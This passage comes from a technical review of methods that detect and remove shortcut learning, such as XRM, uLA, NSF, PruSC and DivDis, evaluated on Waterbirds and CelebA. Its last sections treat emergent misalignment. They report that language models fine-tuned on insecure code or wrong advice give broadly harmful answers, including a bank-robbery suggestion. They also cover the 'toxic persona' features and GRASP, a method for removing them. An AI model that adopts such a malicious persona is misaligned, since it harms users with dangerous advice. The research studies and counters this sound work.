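2. During training, have each twin predict the labels of the other's half. If a prediction differs from the current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the twin's confidence.
3. Continue training on the changed labels until the twins converge.
4. Repeat with different settings and keep the pair that ends with the most changed labels.
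5. Flag every training and validation example whose original label at least one twin gets wrong.
6. Train a final model with group DRO or a similar method, using each combination of class and flag as a group. Choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation groups.

With K classes, the probability of replacing a label in step 2 is

(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1),

where p is the probability that the twin gives to its predicted class. For two classes, this is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a pure guess and 0.9 for a prediction with 95% confidence.

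Suppose both twins use only the background in Waterbirds and predict with 95% confidence. Their predictions contradict only the minority labels, and about 90% of those labels change in the first round. The share of labels that agree with the background rises from 95% to 99.5%, so the labels provide even less training signal for recognizing the birds. Without the label changes, Pezeshki and colleagues expect each twin to classify about half of the minority correctly. Performance fell when they removed either the label changes or the division into halves.

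They also collected results for methods that had no group labels in training or validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. BAM gives each training example its own adjustable term to absorb what the network learns quickly. The method in the last row used true groups in both training and validation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
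| ERM | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Class reweighting | 66.8 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 42.2 | 56.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 58.9 |
| BAM | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| XRM with group DRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Group DRO with true groups | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 80.5 |

JTT did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets and averaged 7.5 points below class reweighting. Some of these figures come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between JTT and XRM is over 20 points. Validation labels are evidently not necessary on these benchmarks.

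XRM still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with four versions of the two-class Colored MNIST. As in the digit and colour tasks of Lin and colleagues, rows with the same match rates have indistinguishable training data, and the spurious feature matches the label on only 10% of test images.

| Training images matched by digit / colour | Core feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Core feature alone |
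|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 85% | digit | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| 75% / 85% | colour | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| 85% / 75% | digit | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| 85% / 75% | colour | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM improved on ERM when the core feature was the digit and made accuracy much worse when it was the colour. The third row is an advance on EIIL, which failed when the digit predicted the label better than colour did. A validation set with group labels would distinguish the first row from the second, but no method of counting changed labels could, because the twins are trained on the same data in both.

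The count in step 4 has a similar weakness. On Waterbirds, settings that changed more labels also gave higher worst-group accuracy, but checking this required known groups. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a method for training on wrong labels, treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as a sign that the label is wrong. In a dataset with many labelling errors, the twins with the most changed labels might be the ones that corrected the most errors.

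### A fixed stand-in for the shortcut

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) replaces the early network with a simple classifier on features learned without class labels. The method, uLA, has four steps.

1. Train a network on the images alone by self-supervised learning, for example by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same photograph.
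2. Freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features, using the class labels. Treat this classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network with a new final layer. During training, add to its score for each class the logarithm of how often that class occurs among examples with the same stand-in prediction, multiplied by an adjustable strength. Leave this term out at test time.
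4. Measure validation accuracy separately for every combination of true class and stand-in prediction, and keep the model with the best average or the best minimum.

If the stand-in used only the background in Waterbirds, the four combinations in step 4 would be the four true groups, and the lowest of their accuracies would be the true worst-group accuracy, obtained without any background labels. If the stand-in classified every bird correctly, no validation image would fall into the two mismatched combinations, so the score would not measure performance on the minority groups.

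With no group labels, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues skipped the first step and used a network pretrained on ImageNet. MaskTune, which also uses no group labels, hides parts of the input in a second round of training. It reached 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA.

They tested the validation score on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, with α at 0.99. Across many combinations of settings, the score's correlation with test accuracy averaged over groups was 0.82. The correlation was 0.69 with a stand-in trained in the ordinary way, which can fit the whole training set. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of self-supervised features is plausible but not firmly established.

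uLA avoids the assumption that the shortcut comes first during training, but it still assumes that a linear classifier will rely on the shortcut more than on the core feature. Better features could weaken that assumption by making the core feature easier to use. Tsirigotis and colleagues also tune the training time of the stand-in, and a score that depends on the stand-in is an uncertain guide to which stand-in is best.

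Group labels can't guide tuning for a group that is missing from the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where the task is to name the object's shape. When each shape appeared in only three of the six colours in training and validation, average accuracy over all shape-colour combinations was 47.7% for ERM, 46.0% for group DRO with true groups and 80.5% for uLA. They attribute uLA's gain to self-supervised pretraining, since its stand-in for colour labels recovered the colours poorly.

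## What signals can replace early learning?

XRM and uLA remove the need to stop a network at the right moment, but both still assume that the shortcut is easier to use than the core feature. Other methods look for traces of the shortcut in a fully trained network, or train several networks to disagree with each other. Each replaces the early-learning assumption with another that is not always weaker.

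### Blurring the images after training

A fully trained network makes no errors on the Waterbirds training images, but Kumar argues that it still fits majority and minority images differently. A single rule based on the background works for the majority images. That rule fails on minority images, so the network has to memorize them individually, and its memorized answers should change more easily when the images are altered.

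1. Train a network with ERM until it converges.
2. Blur every training image, and flag those whose predicted class changes. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width.
3. Divide each class into flagged and unflagged images.
4. Train a new network from the same starting point, drawing equally from each of these sets.

The procedure doesn't require choosing a stopping time or thresholding a score. The table shows the percentage of training images flagged in each group, and test accuracy in percent.

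| Group | Flagged | ERM | Rebalanced by blur test | Rebalanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 70.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6 | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, but accuracy on landbirds on water rose only 3.2 points. A likely reason is that most of the flagged landbirds are on land. Landbirds on land are so numerous that the 7.3% flagged amount to about 255 images, compared with 130 flagged landbirds on water. Rebalancing therefore raises the share of landbirds shown on water only from 5% to about 18%, while the share of waterbirds shown on land rises from 5% to about 26%.

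The new sampling also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. Idrissi and colleagues found that class reweighting alone did about as well as JTT on Waterbirds, so some of the gain may come from balancing the classes. Kumar did not test a class-balanced baseline, run a matched comparison against other detectors, or try other blur sizes. The results also come from only one dataset and one training run.

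The test may work for a reason other than memorization. A strong blur removes the detail that identifies a bird but leaves the colours and coarse shapes of a lake or forest. If a network uses both the bird and the background, blurring a minority image could leave only the background to determine the answer, whether or not the network had memorized that image. Kumar's preliminary finding that the signal is weaker earlier in training fits both explanations, because blurring can't cause an error on an image that the network already misclassifies.

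If this second explanation is right, the test works only if the shortcut survives blurring better than the core feature does. That is plausible for a background but not for a fine texture or a small metal token in an X-ray. Blurring only the background would help distinguish the two explanations. Memorized answers should still change, but under the second explanation the network should keep its answer because the bird is still clear.

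### Neurons that memorize minority examples

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for memorization inside a network trained on Waterbirds. They switched off the one to three neurons (here, whole channels of a convolutional layer) with the largest gradients for a group, then measured the change in the group's training accuracy. It changed by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these neurons stored particular training images instead of general knowledge about birds.

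This only weakly supports Kumar's explanation, because the network had not securely fitted most of its minority images. Its training accuracy was 48% on landbirds on water and 70% on waterbirds on land. Many images in such groups probably lie close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the prediction. Neither paper tests whether the images that change class when blurred are the ones that depend on these neurons.

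You and colleagues also used the neurons to correct the network. In each epoch of a second training phase, they copied the network without the most influential 0.01% of its neurons and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. The second phase helped when it began after 40, 50 or 60 epochs of ordinary training, but not after 30, when the network had not yet converged. So the method avoids early stopping, but they still used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the final model.

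### Distance from the class centre

Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), a method by Li and colleagues, uses where examples lie in a trained network's feature space. It assumes the shortcut is strong enough to pull minority examples closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their own.

Their theoretical model shows how strong the shortcut has to be. Each example has a label y and a shortcut a, both +1 or −1, and its features are (Ba, y, noise), where B is the shortcut's strength. The centre of class y is then ((2α − 1)By, y, 0). Comparing an example's squared distances to the two centres shows that it is closer to its own if

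1 + (2α − 1)B² · ay > 0.

On majority examples, ay is 1, so the condition always holds. On minority examples, ay is −1, so they are closer to the wrong centre exactly when (2α − 1)B² > 1.

This is the strength condition for early learning, with B² as the shortcut's strength and 1 as the core feature's. NSF applies it to the features of a trained network, so B depends on what the network has learned, but the shortcut must still dominate to the same degree. B must be above 1.05 at α = 0.95 and above 2.24 at α = 0.6.

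NSF does have an advantage when the condition fails. In the model, NSF flags no examples if the shortcut is too weak, whereas EIIL can produce a harmful split. One experiment gives this some support. When Li and colleagues made gender the label and hair colour the shortcut in CelebA, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4%, though average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. Wrong labels would still cause false flags, because a mislabelled majority example is also closer to the other class's centre.

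The full method has five steps.

1. Train a network with ERM and record its features.
2. Calculate the centre of each class, and flag examples that are closer to the centre of another class.
3. Average the mean features of the flagged and unflagged examples in each class, giving both equal weight. In the model, the shortcut cancels out of this average.
4. Learn to rescale and shift each feature so that examples move toward the average for their class.
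5. Train a new classifier on the altered features, drawing equally from flagged and unflagged examples.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | ERM | NSF | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 79.5 | 69.9 |
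| CheXpert | 31.2 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

The flagged groups contribute to these results. When Li and colleagues used random examples instead to learn the feature changes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%.

However, NSF learns those changes from validation data, and in the Waterbirds validation set each class appears equally often on land and water. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out how much this helps. They cite an earlier result in which refitting only the last layer on a class-balanced sample of validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.6%. When they used a class-balanced sample of training images instead, they got 75.5%. The balanced backgrounds may therefore have raised NSF's Waterbirds figure considerably, and arranging them required knowing the groups.

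### Pruning a trained network

Le and colleagues also start from a converged network, but their method, PruSC, removes connections from it. They assume that the shortcut shapes the clusters in the network's last hidden layer.

1. Train a network with ERM and cluster all training examples by their activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Build a class-balanced subset, typically a tenth of the data. Include every example that lies in a cluster dominated by another class, then fill up each class with equal draws from its own clusters and the mixed ones.
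3. Freeze the weights and learn which connections to keep. The loss rewards similar activations for examples of one class from different clusters, and penalizes similar activations for examples from the same cluster.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the subset.

Clustering the CelebA examples into eight groups gave some evidence for the assumption. Gender matched the most common gender in the cluster for 97.3% of examples, and hair colour matched the most common hair colour for 97.0%. With all examples in a single cluster, the figures would be 58% for gender and 85% for hair colour, so the eight clusters reflect gender much more closely than chance would explain.

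PruSC raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. The loss in step 3 was essential. When Le and colleagues pruned without the part of that loss that compares examples across clusters, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.8%, even after fine-tuning on the same subset. Fine-tuning the whole network on that subset without pruning gave 78.9%.

The skin photographs described earlier are a harder test because the coloured patch appears in 41% of the training images, and all of those are benign, so no list of training examples could include a malignant image with a patch. Le and colleagues added patches to malignant images for evaluation. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for ERM and 75.1% for PruSC. PruSC's loss can work without such counterexamples, probably because benign images with and without patches fall into different clusters, and making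 their activations more similar reduces the influence of the patch.

PruSC can also reduce several correlations at once. Le and colleagues measured accuracy on the smallest group for each of six attributes in CelebA, including gender, beards and make-up. It was between 89% and 92% for PruSC and between 42% and 88% for ERM. However, the worst accuracy among groups defined by age fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

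Although PruSC uses no group labels, its settings are hard to check without them. On CelebA, results were unstable with fewer than eight clusters. Removing 40% to 50% of the connections worked best for the worst-performing group, but average accuracy changed little until more than 70% were removed, so it gives little guidance about how much to prune.

### Training classifiers to disagree

All the methods above need some signal of which examples the shortcut gets wrong. A different approach is to train several classifiers that use different features and choose between them afterwards. This is possible even when α is 1 and the training set has no minority examples.

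Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses one network with several final classifiers, called heads. Besides the labelled training set, it needs unlabelled images in which the core feature and the shortcut do not always occur together.

1. Train every head to predict the labels in the training set.
2. At the same time, make the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images as close to statistically independent as possible.
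3. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, label a few of them, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on these.

Step 2 aims for independence because a classifier and its exact opposite would disagree on every image while using the same feature. In Waterbirds, one head would ideally learn the bird and the other the background. A correctly labelled photograph of a waterbird on land would then show which head learned which. This supplies the information that, according to Lin and colleagues' theorem, the training data cannot provide. If labels are unreliable, it could take more photographs to be sure.

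Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds after removing all minority images from the training set. It reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 36.0% for two independently trained networks with the same selection step. On the original datasets, with settings chosen by average accuracy, DivDis reached 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, well above JTT's results under the same rule.

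D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after the other. The first uses ERM. The second also fits the training labels, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. With two classes, the penalty is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. If both are 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7. If the second network gives 0.1 instead, it falls to about 0.2.

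On Domino images with α at 1, ERM was 50.0% accurate on test images without the correlation. The better D-BAT network was 73.3% accurate when the unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT's accuracy was only 58.0%. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabelled images can introduce a new shortcut, because the second network may learn to recognise those images and answer differently on them.

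### When disagreement finds the core feature

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the shortcut indicates the right class in the unlabelled data, and found that DivDis and D-BAT need different rates.

Suppose the first classifier uses only the shortcut. If the shortcut is always wrong on the unlabelled images, a classifier that uses the core feature disagrees with the first on every image, and D-BAT rewards this disagreement. If the shortcut is right half the time, the core feature is independent of it, and DivDis rewards this independence. In this second case, D-BAT would favour a classifier that reverses the shortcut, because it disagrees with the first on every image, while one that uses the core feature disagrees on only half. On the Domino images, D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always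 wrong, and DivDis did best when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these rates.

The DivDis result on Waterbirds is less general than it looks because the unlabelled images came from the standard validation set, where backgrounds are balanced. Balanced backgrounds are the best case for DivDis, and someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell whether their own unlabelled data are equally favourable.

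The choice of network matters as well. On Waterbirds without minority images and on a dataset of household objects, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which combination would work. Training more classifiers did not compensate for a worse choice. With a particular vision transformer, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on this version of Waterbirds was 57.1% with both two and five classifiers.

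Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement guarantees very little by itself. For n test examples with two classes, there is a set of 2n − 1 classifiers in which any two agree on at most half the examples, yet none is more than 50% accurate. DivDis and D-BAT can succeed with two classifiers only because networks are more likely to learn some functions than others. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise describe D-BAT as looking for a good classifier among the few simplest ones. With these methods, the shortcut no longer has to be the simplest feature, but the core feature still has to be simple enough for the network to find.

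In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a fully connected network and 56.7% using a convolutional one. With another set, the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%. Each network did better with the set that contradicted the feature it tended to learn by itself. Choosing good unlabelled data therefore requires knowing something about what the first network has learned.

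These failures occurred even though Benoit and colleagues always used the true labels to pick the best classifier. Later work tries to relax the requirements. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a method that needs no separate unlabelled dataset. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) encourages confident but selective disagreement, and reports results that match or beat earlier methods when the shortcut predicts every training label.

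### How the replacement assumptions compare

None of the methods in the table needs to inspect a network early in training. They differ in what they assume about the shortcut's behavior, and in whether anyone has tested them beyond the easy benchmarks.

| Method | What has to hold | Most relevant test beyond the easy benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Blur test | The network relies on the shortcut for majority images, and minority images are more fragile | None |
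| NSF | The shortcut outweighs the core feature in the trained network | Swapped label and shortcut in CelebA |
| PruSC | The shortcut shapes the clusters of activations | Patches on 41% of skin photographs |
| DivDis and D-BAT | The unlabelled data separate the features in suitable proportions, and the network can find the core feature | No minority examples in training |

The blur test, NSF and PruSC all need the shortcut to have a large influence on the trained network, though the network can learn it at any time. A network that relies about equally on the shortcut and the intended feature would give all three a less clear signal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker shortcuts may limit NSF.

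The evaluations of these methods and of DivDis and D-BAT do not include the slow version of SpuCoSun or the hard staircase and hard Domino data on which JTT and SPARE failed. Hard Domino would test the blur method particularly well because blurring might damage its animals and vehicles about equally. With α = 0.95, NSF would require the shortcut to be only slightly stronger, but two features of similar difficulty may not differ by that much.

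In theory, DivDis and D-BAT have the best chance on such data because they do not depend on which feature is learned first. However, hard Domino's training set includes minority examples, which a head that uses only the shortcut cannot fit. Lee and colleagues note that DivDis does not produce diverse classifiers when only one function fits the training data well. Minority examples, which most detectors need, therefore make it harder to train a separate classifier for the shortcut.

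PruSC's result on the skin photographs shows that a shortcut need not appear in most images, but it doesn't address shortcuts with a weak signal, because a bright patch is easy for a network to represent and cluster by. Of the approaches described so far, only pruning the hardest training examples was designed for shortcuts too weak to show up in early errors, and it can make matters worse when the shortcut is strong.

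## Does the assumption carry over to fine-tuned language models?

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at one task. The people who assemble that dataset may give every example another shared trait, such as a political slant or a persona (the character and attitude of an imagined speaker). The model can learn this trait along with the task and then show it on unrelated subjects.

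In the terms used for images, such a shortcut has an α of 1, so a detector has no minority examples to list, as in the original Domino images. A background misleads a bird classifier on other pictures of birds, but a persona learned from programming examples can affect answers on unrelated subjects, such as history or personal problems.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a hidden security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), with insecure code and with wrong advice in eight other fields.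 A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues that kept the same answers but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as testing a security scanner. Fine-tuning on these examples did not cause broad misalignment, which indicates that insecure code alone is not the cause.

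Giordani also compared the gradients that the two datasets produce in the same model. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed, even though the target answers were identical. The opposition is weaker evidence than it seems, because Giordani first subtracted the average gradient. If that average covered both datasets, the subtraction alone would make the two groups point in opposite directions.

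### The persona as a shortcut

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. In their account, the way Betley and colleagues' data came about put both the task (writing insecure code) and a malicious persona into every example. They describe a model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

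P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x).

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona, P(p | x), for all kinds of prompts, so the persona also appears in answers unrelated to code.

Research on the models' internal activations supports this account. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%, and traces such features to stories about villains and domination in pretraining data. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify a persona that the model already represents.

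But the persona may not be a single thing. Wang and colleagues identified ten features that strongly affect misalignment, and different datasets activated different combinations of them. Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one combination of topic and task at a time, such as medical tutoring or financial advice. Misalignment was typically highest on prompts with the same task as the training data, and the topic mattered less.

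Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training, returning the model to its previous behavior. The misaligned model and the original pretrained model assigned similarly high probabilities to one harmful answer. But Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

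### Finding the shortcut in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), looks for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and learns a correction ΔW for each. A singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

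ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern, v, in a layer's input and adds another, u, to the layer's output. The singular value σ is the size of the piece. Under three assumptions, the first piece approximately matches the shortcut.

- The shortcut is coherent and low-rank. In the simplest case, every example's gradient contains the same piece, u_S v_Sᵀ, in varying but always positive amounts.
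- The task is varied. Insecure code includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords, so the average task gradient spreads over r directions of roughly equal size.
- The correlation is surprising. The pretrained model gives a low probability to this persona appearing with this task, so learning the connection produces a large gradient.

Let s be the average strength of the shortcut's gradient, m the overall size of the average task gradient and N the number of examples. The shortcut's gradients all point the same way, so they add up to Ns in one direction. The task's largest direction adds up to at most about Nm/√r. Comparing these totals gives the bound

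|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r) − noise,

where the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Each factor on the left is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose the task has 25 directions and the dataset is large enough to ignore the noise. If the shortcut's gradient is four times the size of the task's, the bound is 1 − 2/(4 × 5) = 0.9, so both vectors must lie within about 26 degrees of the shortcut's vector. If the shortcut's gradient is only a tenth the size of the task's, the bound is 1 − 20/5 = −3, which is vacuous because the left side can't be negative. Each task direction has size m/5, twice that of the shortcut, so the first piece would probably belong to the task.

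Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the vacuous case as an advantage, since the theorem guarantees nothing when the correlation is unsurprising. But ΔW always has a first piece, and GRASP as written removes it whatever it represents. Gilligan-Lee et al. recommend inspecting that piece and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it, because a desired change can also be coherent and surprising. For example, if every fine-tuning example taught a model to answer in verse, GRASP might remove that behaviour.

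The third assumption also has less support than the first two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful personas more surprising, which increases their gradients. Wang and colleagues' result without safety training gives no sign of such an effect, although they measured behaviour and not gradients. The proof also treats ΔW as a simple sum of gradients, but in real training the gradients change as the model learns.

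### Retraining without the shortcut

GRASP uses the first piece of each correction to limit what a second round of fine-tuning can learn.

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. Calculate u₁ and v₁ for every correction matrix, then discard the corrections themselves.
3. Fine-tune again from the pretrained model. At each step, replace the gradient G of each matrix with G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

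The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would strengthen the shortcut. It doesn't change what the pretrained model already represents in that direction, which may be useful for the task. Under the three assumptions, the subtraction removes nearly all of the shortcut's gradient and a share of the task's gradient on the order of 1/√r.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets:

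- 6,000 examples of insecure code, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The task score is the percentage of new programming requests that the model answers with vulnerable code.
- 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely its medical answers follow the instructions used to write that advice.
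- 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, with the same chat model. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures the financial substance of its answers.

Trying to preserve a harmful skill tests whether training can teach the task without the persona. For the first two datasets, side effects are measured as the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones. For the third, they are the political lean of text on non-financial topics, from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

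| Dataset | Method | Side effects | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Insecure code | CAFT-PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Insecure code | CAFT-SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Insecure code | Gradient projection with labels, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| Insecure code | GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Medical advice | Activation removal in training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
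| Medical advice | Activation removal when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| Medical advice | GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |
| Finance | No fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Finance | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Finance | Activation removal in training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Finance | Activation removal when answering | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| Finance | GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

CAFT, an earlier method, removes labelled concepts from the model's activations during training. The two versions of activation removal work similarly but use GRASP's unlabelled directions. The labelled form of gradient projection finds its direction by comparing aligned and misaligned answers.

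The insecure-code result is the strongest. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code for 39.9% of the programming requests. Measured from that baseline, GRASP kept 97% of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning produced. Counting incoherent answers, the misalignment rate fell from 59.1% to 0.0%.

For medical advice, removing activations during training gave a higher task score than GRASP but left more misalignment. The differences come from few answers, since each percentage point represents at most eight of the 800, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give no figures for variation between runs.

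On the finance data, GRASP cut the rightward drift from 0.137 to 0.061, and the model trained with it gave more substantive advice than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But the model scored highest before any fine-tuning, so this dataset does not test whether GRASP preserves an improvement in the task. It also differs from the other two datasets in that 30% of its documents lack the slant. Those documents are neutral, not left-leaning, so, like the faces without eyeglasses described earlier, they don't contradict the shortcut.

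### What replaces simplicity and early learning

Detectors for images often measure simplicity by the shape of a decision boundary or the time a network takes to learn a feature. GRASP considers a shortcut simple if it changes the weights in very few directions and has a large gradient. This resembles the strength condition, which requires the shortcut to be stronger than the core feature when α is 1. GRASP's bound is easier to meet when the task is varied, because the shortcut only has to stand out from each of the task's r directions.

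GRASP does not need the early-learning assumption because it uses the weights after fine-tuning. A shortcut learned near the end could still dominate the weight change ΔW if it changed the weights enough. GRASP also outputs a direction in each weight matrix rather than a list of examples, so it can be useful even when every example contains the shortcut.

In the medical and finance experiments, the first piece accounted for 60.2% and 63.4% of the squared size of ΔW on average, and its singular value was 2.3 and 2.8 times the next. One direction therefore dominated, but that alone doesn't show it was the persona. Removing it gave better evidence, because the side effects fell while performance on the task stayed largely intact. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions. A uniform task with a many-sided persona would be a harder test, as the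 hard Domino images were for JTT and SPARE.

Pretraining also plays a different role in language models. Lim and colleagues found that, on photographs of cats and dogs, pretraining on ImageNet made the animals more available to the network than the shortcut. Pretraining on text can instead supply the shortcut, because it teaches a model the personas that fine-tuning later amplifies.

### Why general misalignment is easier to learn

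A model could fit the insecure-code data by being malicious only when it writes code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with general misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of weight change, and stability is how well the fit survives small disturbances to the weights.

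Earlier work by the same group helps explain the difference. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that removing one direction from the activations neutralized misalignment across models fine-tuned on different data. If the model already has a direction for general misalignment, fine-tuning can produce the general solution by strengthening it, while the narrow solution also has to restrict the behaviour to one subject.

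Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule. No schedule gave substantially better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They varied only the schedule, so other changes to training might still work.

Reinforcement learning gives further evidence. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers without showing them any examples to copy, and the models still became broadly misaligned. The reward is a single number per answer, which carries little information, so they suggested that general misalignment is "easy to specify".

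These findings extend the idea of simplicity bias to language models, but they don't show whether models learn shortcuts first. They concern how efficient and stable a solution is, and a model could reach the more efficient solution late in training.

### Which feature do language models learn first?

The most direct evidence of an early shortcut comes from pretraining. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tracked OLMo2, an open model, across saved checkpoints. The model's accuracy on prompts containing a negation fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. It probably first learned a shortcut that favours the answer that would be right without the negation.

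Studies cited in *Position* (2026) likewise found that language models learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early. *Position* cautions that models may learn these patterns first because they are common, not because they are simple. If so, a model could learn a persona early in fine-tuning when every example shares it, even if the persona is complex.

Some researchers already use early losses to choose language-model training data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes training a small model for about a third of an epoch, tracking the loss on every example, and repeating the difficult examples when training the main model, which lowered validation loss. Like JTT, the method assumes that examples with low early loss contain an easy feature. Validation loss is an average, so the improvement does not show that the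 repeated examples contradict a shortcut.

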